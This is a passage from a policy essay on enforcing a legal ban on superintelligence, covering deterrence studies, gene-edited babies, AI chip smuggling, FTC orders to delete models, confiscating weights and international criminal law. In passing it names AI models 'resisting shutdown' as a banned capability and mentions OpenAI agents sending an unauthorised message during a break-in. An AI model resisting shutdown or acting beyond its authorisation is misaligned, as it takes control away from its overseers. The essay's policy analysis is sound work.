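The window also depends on the violator's resources. A leading company could move fastest, but the authorities know where it is and could station inspectors there. Even OpenAI's 68-day delay would leave almost ten months to stop the work if the window were a year, but it would be far too long if the window were a month. A hidden project would be harder to find but should progress more slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that one using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion,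 in which AI rapidly improves itself. Investigators as slow as those in Syria or Iraq could still find such a project in time. But the Soviet biological programme lasted 14 years before Pasechnik defected, and the hidden chips would become more useful every year as algorithms improved.

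## How researchers, executives and companies respond to penalties

Slow investigations also weaken deterrence, because people seem to care more about the chance of arrest than the length of the sentence. Most of the evidence comes from studies of theft, violence and drug dealing, and less of it from studies of companies. Nobody has tested how people react to a ban on superintelligence, but two recent cases are fairly similar: a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, and brokers accused of shipping AI chips to China without a licence.

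### The chance of arrest and the length of the sentence

*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, found that police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), which draws on the economics literature, similarly found that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful jobs, but that there is far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

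The deterrent effect of prison sentences is hard to measure because crime rates also affect sentence length. A state with a lot of crime may lengthen its sentences, so long sentences and high crime can occur together even if the sentences deter. Prison also lowers crime by confining offenders, even if it deters no one. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a later chapter with the same title, identifies five studies that give convincing evidence despite these problems.

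Two studies found that the threat of prison affected behaviour. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced imminent prison, even for a short time. In California, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Researchers compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second but convicted of something less serious. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group with two serious convictions.

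The other three found little or no deterrent effect. Richmond, Virginia, sent armed offenders with criminal records to federal court, where sentences were much longer, but this had no apparent effect on gun murders. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. In a national survey, young men who reached that age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

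Nagin infers that a short prison term can deter much more than no prison at all, but that adding years to a long term deters little more. If that holds for AI developers, the threat of life imprisonment in the British draft would deter them little more than the 20 years in the American bill.

People can lose their jobs, friends and reputations after an arrest, whatever the court later decides, which may be why the chance of arrest matters so much in deterring crime. Police also prevent crime by being present. In one experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin found little evidence that faster responses or better investigations make arrest more likely. These findings favour putting evaluators inside AI companies over hiring more detectives. But when German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery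 rose sharply while fraud was less affected. Secret AI training resembles fraud more than robbery, so evaluators would have to examine the work as well as be present.

Researchers disagree about how much the speed of punishment matters. A review published by NSI (2024) ranks speed second in importance, behind the likelihood of punishment and ahead of its severity. Nagin thinks the effect of speed is unclear even in theory, because someone who expects prison may prefer to get it over with.

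A few highly paid specialists might respond differently from the people in these studies, many of whom were young or already had criminal records. An executive who plans a project for years with legal advice is more likely to know the maximum sentence and take it into account. An executive would also lose more income and standing if arrested. Chalfin and McCrary's finding about lawful jobs probably applies well here, since engineers who can earn just as much from permitted AI work have less reason to join an illegal project. That would no longer hold if a ban left them no comparable work.

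According to Nagin, imprisoning people under California's law probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. Cost matters much less for a superintelligence ban, but a deterrent effect of that size would be far too small. In the earlier example of 20 developers who each have a 1 percent chance of violating the ban in any year, cutting that chance by 20 percent raises the probability of 30 years without a violation from 0.2 percent to only 0.8 percent.

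### Fines, prosecutions and inspections of companies

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime to compare new laws, punitive sanctions such as fines and prosecutions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, though this result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The paper suggests that regular inspections may have a substantial effect if the regulator also cooperates with the industry or educates it.

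The same research group had published a more detailed review in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). Many of its results are correlations, where zero means no relationship and a positive number means less crime.

| Measure | Effect on individuals | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.029 (11 results), not significant | 0.083 (10 results), not significant |
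| Regulatory policy | 0.095 (2 results), significant | −0.061 (18 results), not significant |
| Combination | 0.096 (5 results), significant | 0.114 (6 results), significant |

Even the statistically significant effects are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.114 means enforcement accounts for about 1.3 percent of the variation in offending between companies.

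The evidence also conflicts. Eight results that compared groups of companies, instead of measuring correlations, show a large and significant benefit from regulation. Of the 25 average effects in the review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, and only four of those were significant. Older studies and studies without experimental designs generally found stronger deterrence, which suggests that better research might find even weaker deterrence. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' later one.

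Nearly half of the 2014 results concern environmental offences, and another 30 percent concern financial offences. Fines for corporate crime are often smaller than the harm, so these studies reveal little about how a company would react to the threat of dissolution, or its chief executive to the threat of 20 years in prison. Averages across many companies are also a poor guide to how five or ten AI laboratories would behave. The research does cast doubt on whether criminal penalties could enforce a ban without regular inspections.

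Simpson and colleagues suggest why inspections might influence managers more than companies. A manager may know the inspector personally, and one who is responsible for compliance could be reprimanded or dismissed over a violation. A large company may react slowly to new rules or defy them. In an AI laboratory, a resident evaluator would deal with the same few research leaders every week.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

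In 2018 He Jiankui, then an associate professor in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Such edits can pass to later generations. Chinese regulations had forbidden them since 2003, but no criminal law specifically covered them. According to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, he forged approvals from ethics boards to recruit couples in which the man had HIV and the woman didn't.

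The authorities learned of the experiment too late to prevent the birth of twin girls. Zhang (2019), in *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*, reports that they began investigating immediately after He Jiankui announced the births that November. By then another woman was pregnant, and the immediate response didn't prevent the birth of a third child, which the court later confirmed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*.

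On 30 December 2019, thirteen months after the announcement, a court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. All three had pleaded guilty. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000 (Xinhua, *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial*, 2019). It sentenced his colleagues to two years and 18 months, and suspended the shorter sentence (Xinhua, *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing*, 2019).

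The court found that He Jiankui had acted "in the pursuit of fame and profit". A secret experiment couldn't have made him famous, so he must have expected people to find out. Knowing they will be discovered doesn't deter people who expect to be admired for what they did. The same could be true of an AI developer who wanted credit for building the first superintelligence.

Since March 2021, it has been a crime in China to implant a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal, punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven in especially serious ones. The new law made the offence explicit, but the maximum for serious cases does not exceed the sentence He Jiankui had already received. Because the crime is implantation, the authorities can intervene before a pregnancy begins, and scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory.

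The three children are still the only publicly known gene-edited babies. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos. He said he would seek official approval, but Russia's health ministry considered such work premature. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research, proposing experiments on embryos that he said he wouldn't implant.

Companies have since begun preparing for a time when implantation might be legal. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for similar research. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates,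 where the rules are looser. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The rules seem to have restrained implantation much more than the research that would make it practical. A superintelligence ban written the same way could leave companies free to develop every precursor ability and lobby for permission to take the last step, which would become more tempting as the technology improved. This supports the precursor offences in the American and British bills. However, a scientist can keep an embryo in a dish more easily than a company can contain a capable AI agent.

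It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from fear of prison. Most scientists considered implanting edited embryos unsafe, and many couples can avoid passing on a disease by testing ordinary embryos. A short record without violations is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose 50 teams could have produced a gene-edited baby in each of the seven years since 2019, and none did. Even if each team had a 0.85 percent chance of a violation per year, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing none in those 350 team-years. If each of 20 AI developers had the same annual chance of a violation, the probability of going 30 years without one would be only about 0.6 percent.

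### Smuggling AI chips

Under American law, people who wilfully export advanced AI chips without a required licence face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Prosecutors allege that people smuggled chips on a large scale despite this penalty, even though chips should be easier to control than an AI capability.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes cases that prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026. They have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In each case, a front company bought the chips legally from American suppliers, the paperwork named a buyer who never received them, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirected them to China. One alleged front was a property company in Tampa, Florida.

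In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on suspicion of smuggling servers containing controlled chips (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The shipments allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

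The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that in March prosecutors charged three people there, including a co-founder, with helping to send at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. Prosecutors say the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. If so, inspections deter only when the inspector checks that the machines are real. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also mentions relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

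The profits may explain why a maximum sentence of 20 years didn't deter the smugglers. Suppose a broker makes $30 million, or 10 percent, on a $300 million shipment and has a 10 percent chance of a 20-year sentence. The expected sentence is two years, so the threat deters only brokers who value a year of freedom at more than $15 million. If the chance of that sentence rose to 50 percent, the threat would deter anyone who valued a year at more than $3 million.

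In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The value alleged in the Super Micro case and the four cases that Faisal describes totals about $3.5 billion. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 87,000 chips over several years. Even if every allegation is true, the prosecutions account for fewer chips than the central estimate for 2024 alone.

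Even so, China would probably have bought many more chips without the law, and smugglers must pay middlemen and do without normal support from the manufacturer. This could count as success for a policy meant to slow Chinese AI development, but a ban on superintelligence can tolerate fewer violations. If the 140,000 chips were all Nvidia H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations in about eight days, at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume for their draft treaty.

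Some transfers may not require smuggling. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department has said that shipping advanced chips to five countries will require a licence, with an exception for some American businesses. Each such rule closes one route, but the brokers have already shown they can use several countries.

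### Staff, suppliers and investors

Supporters of a ban can answer that training a leading AI model takes far more people than smuggling chips does, and that engineers, suppliers or investors may refuse to take part. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, one of the AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course, according to Fortune. Yet Scholz still worked at a leading AI company. Employees who share this view may think they can do more good from inside, so it's unclear from their support for a ban how many people would leave if the work became illegal.

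Past conflicts at technology companies suggest that staff can greatly influence company decisions, though not always in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. Many employees admired Altman, and many owned valuable shares. Loyalty and money could also keep a team together under a ban.

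In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But the project continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Employees who refuse to take part can therefore end their company's involvement without stopping the work. A criminal ban would be more effective than a protest if it also deterred other contractors from taking over.

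In the earlier example, ten essential specialists each had a 30 percent chance of leaving, so the chance that all ten would stay was only 3 percent. If the company can replace four out of five who leave, the chance of losing a given position for good falls to 6 percent, and the chance of keeping all ten filled rises to 54 percent (0.94^10). The argument from staff therefore depends heavily on how scarce the skills are.

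Criminal liability doesn't always stop engineers from helping a company break the law. For about six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote and maintained the software, and one later received 40 months in prison. Outside researchers began to expose the scheme when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. Some engineers may have thought that the company would protect them or that regulators would never notice.

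People can refuse only if they know what they are helping with. Some of the doctors who implanted He Jiankui's embryos reportedly didn't know about the editing. Several American scientists did know of his plans, and some tried to dissuade him, but none alerted the public before the twins were born. A company could also hide the purpose of a training run from most of its staff by telling them it was for an ordinary product. The British draft excuses people who couldn't reasonably have known. This is fair to them, but it means the threat of punishment doesn't deter them from helping.

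Suppliers with plenty of legal customers have little to gain from an illegal one. Nvidia said after the Super Micro charges that strict compliance was a priority. But the smuggling cases began with legal sales and the goods were diverted later, so even a cautious supplier would have needed information about the final buyer to prevent them. An AI company that already owns its chips can also keep training for some time after its suppliers stop selling to it.

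Super Micro's shares fell 20 percent in a day when prosecutors charged the three people at the company. A fall of that size at an AI company worth $1 trillion would cost shareholders $200 billion, whereas the British draft's fine of 10 percent of turnover would cost a company with $50 billion in sales $5 billion. But share prices don't always fall when a company is punished for breaking the law. When news broke in 2019 that Facebook would pay $5 billion for privacy violations, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, its shares rose because investors had expected the fine and the business could continue. Investors should worry more about a bill that threatens to dissolve the company.

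Scaring investors may only make an illegal business more expensive to finance. American banks have largely avoided cannabis shops that are legal under state law but illegal under federal law, yet the industry sells roughly $30 billion a year. Federal prosecutors mostly left those shops alone, so an enforced ban would probably deter more investors. But an AI company with large profits or a billionaire founder could still pay for much of its work without them.

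### Rivals, fortunes and pardons

Money can also reduce the penalty itself. Changpeng Zhao, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. He served a four-month sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Wealth and fame don't guarantee leniency, since Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded a rival exchange, was sentenced to 25 years for fraud. But a president who wants America to build superintelligence first might well pardon someone who violated a ban to achieve that.

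Suppose a developer has a 30 percent chance of a 20-year sentence, which makes the expected time in prison six years. An even chance of a pardon after one year would reduce that to 3.15 years. Congress could raise the maximum sentence without changing this much, because a pardon cancels whatever remains. The company's penalties might be harder to escape if a court had already dissolved it.

Competition further weakens the threat of punishment. Sanders and Casar hope to remove competitive pressure by binding every American company at once, which can work if each believes that the others will comply. Suppose a developer would accept up to three years in prison to build the system if rivals obey, but up to eight years if they expect a rival to build one. An expected sentence of six years would then deter the developer only if they expect rivals to obey.

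The same law could lead companies to obey or to race to develop the banned capabilities, depending on what they expect of one another. Early enforcement matters a great deal, because one unpunished violation could persuade the other companies that obeying is foolish. Inspectors who can confirm that rivals are complying may do as much good as the threat of prison. But an American court can't assure companies that a laboratory in China is complying.

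## Confiscating and destroying a banned system

If the fear of prison doesn't stop a developer, the authorities can try to take the system away. They can confiscate the profits to make the crime less worthwhile and the chips to make it harder to repeat. Destroying the model is meant to end the danger, but that works only if the offender hasn't kept a copy.

### What the two bills would destroy

Under ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts someone of developing or operating superintelligence, or of automating AI research, must order the forfeiture of any "development or deployment artefact" relevant to the crime. The term covers anything, physical or not, that goes into a superintelligent system or comes out of the work on it. The draft lists six kinds, shown here with what an offender might still have after losing each.

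| What the court must take | What the offender might still have |
|---|---|
| Model weights and trained or partly trained models | Copies that investigators haven't found |
| Training and evaluation datasets | The public sources of much of the data |
| Source code, algorithms and software tools specifically designed or adapted for superintelligence | Published methods and general-purpose software |
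| Hardware, computing infrastructure and specialised equipment | Rented or hidden chips |
| Technical documents, research records and design specifications | What the researchers remember |
| Any copy, derivative or backup of these | Copies held by someone else |

The definition refers only to superintelligent systems, but most convictions would probably be for lesser work, such as making a model better at hacking. A defendant could argue that the court can't take such a model because nobody had begun to develop a superintelligence. Parliament could prevent this argument by adding precursor systems to the definition.

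The clause also has no exception for innocent owners, and many AI companies rent their chips. At $40,000 each, 100,000 chips are worth $4 billion. A cloud company could lose that much because of a customer's crime, unless the judge read the clause narrowly to protect the company's property rights.

The court must then order the destruction of everything it has taken, including ordinary chips that a hospital or university could use. This stops the government from keeping a superintelligence for itself. The only exceptions are items the authorities need as evidence or for an investigation.

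That exception could keep a system in existence for years, even though the law is meant to eliminate it. The weights are the best evidence of what the system can do, and a defendant's appeals may last that long. Before the trial, a preservation notice could forbid the company to delete the weights. The draft doesn't set security standards for storing them or a deadline for destroying them once the case is over, though a minister could use an emergency direction to require other precautions.

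According to its summary, the American bill by Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary doesn't mention waiting for a conviction, so the agency might be able to act sooner than a British court. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, so a useful model with one illegal skill could be kept. But with a little more training, researchers have often restored abilities that developers had trained out of their models, so the agency would have trouble confirming that the skill was gone.

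### American orders to delete models

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete algorithms. Its cases concerned the misuse of personal data, not dangerous abilities. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, reasoned that a company that collects data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm built with it. The FTC first ordered deletion in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested information about Facebook users.

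Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly with biometric data from the app's users. Everalbum also had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and any numerical descriptions of faces that users hadn't consented to.

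Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement for each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. It had to file a fuller report after a year, and the FTC could demand records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. If the law required Everalbum to keep something as evidence, the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete it and confirm the deletion within 30 days after the requirement ended. The British draft would benefit from a similar deadline. However, the Everalbum order didn't assign anyone to search the company's computers for leftover copies.

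Paravision, as Everalbum now calls itself, reported in 2022 that it had submitted the sworn statements on time and that its face recognition ranked among the best in the world. It had trained the products it was then selling on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent. The company had lost its old models but could still make good ones. That was acceptable to the FTC, whose complaint was about the treatment of users' data. Under a capability ban, the new models would also be illegal.

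In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million over a weight-management app marketed to children as young as eight. According to the Justice Department, they also had to destroy any algorithms derived from illegally collected data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, quotes the same 90-day deadline and requirement for sworn confirmation that applied to Everalbum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that deletion might become a standard penalty even when the algorithms aren't the real issue.

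The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores, and the FTC alleged that the system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the system's images and any models or algorithms derived from them. The HIPAA Journal reports that it had 45 days to delete the images, and 60 days to identify outsiders who had received them and tell those outsiders to delete their copies. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that Rite Aid also had to confirm the deletion in writing and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC required a yearly certification from the chief executive and independent assessments of the company's information security. These checks go further than those in the Everalbum case, but assessing a company's security doesn't involve searching for hidden copies.

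A more recent deletion followed a 2014 breach in which the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. It didn't say how long it had used those models, and it is unknown whether other models derived from them survive elsewhere.

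The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not require any deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on the day the FTC released the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as among "the more extreme measures".

In all these cases, the main evidence of deletion was the company's own statement. That may be enough for a business with lawful products to sell, since it would risk a great deal by lying about an old model. But a developer who has already risked 20 years in prison to build a superintelligence has little reason to fear the five-year maximum for perjury under American law. Unless inspectors can find the copies themselves, a deletion order depends on deterrence, like the ban.

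### Why weights are harder to confiscate than uranium

A developer who hands over a model's weights may still have a copy. Uranium can't be copied, so when the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994, Kazakhstan no longer had that material. Inspectors can also compare the amount of uranium a country has with its production records and ask about any that is missing. Police can similarly stop a laboratory's owner from using its equipment by removing it.

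Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte to store. The file is then 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough for a pocket. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 × 10^9 bytes each second, so the time to copy the file is

10^12 / (1.25 × 10^9) = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. OpenAI began its decisive investigation of the Hugging Face break-in 68 days after its agents' first unauthorised message. In that time, the same connection could send more than 7,000 copies.

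A company can protect itself from thieves by limiting how fast data leaves its buildings. At 10 megabits per second, the file would take more than nine days to send, and security staff might notice. The limit does little to stop the company's own leaders, who can lift it or carry a drive out of the building.

Even very good investigators could miss a copy of a banned system. If they find each copy with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that they find all *n* copies is *c*^*n*. If *c* is 95 percent, they have about a 60 percent chance of finding all the copies when there are ten, and about a 36 percent chance when there are twenty.

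Meta lost control of a model in this way in 2023. In February it announced LLaMA, a group of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. The files totaled about 220 gigabytes and would take roughly three minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Meta demanded that websites take down links and download tools, but the copies kept spreading, and within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop.

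A secret project would guard its weights more closely than Meta, which had sent its own to many outsiders. The secret project's weights would also be harder to use. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes at least 13 of them. But this isn't much of an obstacle to a criminal with money, and even MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep 16 H100s without declaring them.

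Even if investigators found every copy, the offender could train the model again, because a court can't confiscate published methods or what the staff have learned. If the cost of reproducing an ability keeps falling 3.9-fold a year, the offender could replace a $1 billion model for about $66 million after a two-year court case. The original team might spend even less, since it knows which experiments failed.

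### What confiscation can still achieve

Unlike weights, chips can't be copied, and a large data centre is hard to move. Seizing one stops its owner from training there or serving millions of users, even if a copy of the model survives elsewhere. A smaller hidden site could still run the copy, but it could run fewer instances at once. That limit helps if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together, but much less if one instance can do the damage.

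The British draft allows hardware to be confiscated only after a conviction, though its suspension notices could stop a company from using the hardware earlier. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a more direct power that Sobel proposed adding to a separate cyber security bill. It would let a minister order data centres to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort.

Seizure is most useful before training finishes. Developers regularly save partly trained models so that they can restart after a fault. An offender could take the latest saved version to another site, but would still need chips to finish training it. If police stopped a run of 10^26 operations when it was 60 percent complete, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 64 weeks to do the rest at the efficiency assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, and 10,000 would need between six and seven weeks. The delay matters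 less if the unfinished model already has the banned ability or can help its makers find a faster method.

Confiscation can also reduce the profit from a banned system. A company can't easily sell an illegal model to the public, because banks, cloud providers and large customers would see what it was selling. A criminal could secretly use a stolen or hidden copy, but would probably earn less than a company that can sell openly. Losing the expected sales may deter investors more than it deters a founder who wants to be first, and it would not deter someone who expects a superintelligence to bring power as well as money.

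### Dissolving the company

The Sanders–Casar bill would destroy the company's system and dissolve the company. The British draft would let the company continue to exist, though perhaps with little more than its debts and the fine.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had about 85,000 employees worldwide and collapsed without any court ordering its dissolution. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents about Enron. The fine was $500,000, but American rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

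A mistaken conviction would be just as hard to undo for an AI company, and the uncertain definitions in a capability ban make mistakes more likely. Prosecutors may also hesitate to use such a drastic penalty. After Andersen's collapse, they settled with many large companies instead of convicting them, partly to protect innocent employees and customers. An AI company whose products run in hospitals and government offices could expect similar caution, which would weaken the threat of punishment.

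Another objection is that a company's people and assets can regroup elsewhere after it closes. Rival firms took on many of Andersen's partners and their clients, including whole offices in some places. An AI team might move even faster. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, Microsoft had already offered to hire them. A liquidator normally sells a failed company's assets to pay its creditors, and an AI company's weights may be among its most valuable assets, so the authorities would have to destroy the weights before the sale.

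Dissolving a laboratory can succeed as a penalty even if its researchers move to other companies, as long as those companies obey the ban. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, its auditors went on to do lawful work elsewhere.

To stop the same people from resuming illegal work, a court would need orders that still bind them at their next employer. British courts can already ban people from running companies for up to 15 years, but neither ControlAI's draft nor the American summary includes a ban on working in AI. A court could also model its order on the Everalbum order, which applied to the company's successors and was to last 20 years. Inspectors will still need someone to answer their questions, so a court might do better to keep the company in existence under supervision until the inspectors finish looking for copies.

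## Prosecution across borders and against governments

A court can imprison a founder or dissolve a company only if it has power over them, and a developer may be able to escape that power by moving abroad. The British draft makes this fairly easy. Its territorial clause, written by ControlAI, makes work an offence only if at least a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom.

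The clause still covers some people who live abroad. A Californian executive who approves the budget and sets the technical goals of a laboratory in London could be guilty of what the laboratory does. If a London head office runs a training project in Texas, a court would have to decide whether the decisions made in London amount to a substantial part of the work. But a British engineer who moves to Dubai and does all the work there commits no offence.

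Parliament has gone further before, in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A similar rule would cover the engineer in Dubai, but the police would still have to bring the engineer home. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own law, so the United Arab Emirates would probably refuse unless it had a similar ban. The threat of prosecution would then mainly deter people who hoped to return to Britain.

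The draft relies on diplomacy to close this gap. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban, hold ministerial talks at least twice a year, and prepare plans in case a superintelligence project is discovered abroad. The plans must cover the armed forces and intelligence services, and the government would have to rehearse them every six months.

The draft's prohibitions also bind the Crown, so British ministries and the armed forces couldn't lawfully build a superintelligence either. But the part on inspections and penalties has no such clause, and British courts presume that an Act doesn't bind the Crown unless its wording makes this clear. A military laboratory could therefore argue that inspectors had no right to enter. The Home Secretary, who would control the inspectors, also belongs to the government they would be investigating.

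### Superintelligence as an international crime

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can try people who run a government or are protected by one. It can prosecute individuals, but not companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. Presidents and ministers have no immunity before it. The judges can impose up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases, and confiscate what a defendant gained from the crime.

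MIRI's idea of extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth" would require a new definition. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC, 2021), lists acts such as murder, extermination and enslavement. They become crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on civilians and knows about the attack. An attack means committing such acts repeatedly to carry out the policy of a state or organisation. A laboratory that trains a model isn't doing any of these things. Even if the model later killed millions of people, its makers wouldn't have taken part in an attack unless a state or organisation had made killing people its policy.

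Prosecutors would also have trouble proving the required state of mind. Unless the statute provides otherwise, a defendant must have wanted the harmful result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted such knowledge as virtual certainty, and a developer who privately puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent is far from certain. MIRI's wording has a similar weakness if "at the expense of" implies a wish to do harm, because today's developers expect people to benefit. The crime would then apply mainly to people who want a catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks no penalty would deter them. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes a separate convention against "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, which would not cover well-meaning developers either.

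In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a broader crime called postericide, defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon compares it to drunk driving because people could be prosecuted for it even if nobody had died. The dangerous conduct would be creating or worsening an "extinction mechanism", a process that could wipe out humanity if it continued. Usually only a state or a large company could do this, so courts would need rules for deciding which of its leaders were responsible.

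McKinnon bases the crime on the security that people living close to extinction would lose. By security she means dependable access to things such as food, health and physical safety, without which people can't enjoy their other rights. International criminal law already protects basic rights against widespread abuse by states and other organisations, so she argues that it should also forbid conduct that threatens the security of those rights for everyone, including people not yet born. She doesn't rely on the badness of extinction itself, because she thinks philosophers' explanations of it fit poorly with criminal law.

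The philosopher Larry May's theory of crimes against humanity would exclude postericide, because it requires that victims be targeted for belonging to a particular group, such as an ethnic or religious minority, and postericide threatens all humans. McKinnon considers this requirement the weakest part of May's theory. May includes it because he thinks attacks on a group deny people's individuality by treating them according to something they didn't choose. McKinnon replies that nobody chooses to have their basic rights violated, so every such violation would meet that test. She prefers Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman's theory, which requires only widespread violations of individual rights.

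Even if McKinnon is right about May, postericide fits AI less well than it fits climate change, the subject of both her examples. She argues that a danger can justify action without a precise probability if we understand well how the losses would occur and the conditions for them are building up. But she also lists AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory, and a defence lawyer could quote her on this. Her definition of recklessness would also exclude many optimistic developers who sincerely believe their systems are safe, because it requires people to be conscious that the danger they are creating is impermissible. ControlAI's draft would cover more of them because its standard is what a reasonable developer would have done.

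McKinnon acknowledges that international law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment like postericide. The Rome Statute contains a partial precedent, since it makes unjustified experiments on people in an enemy's power a war crime if the experiments "seriously endanger" those people's health. However, that crime has identifiable victims, and postericide might have none until it was too late.

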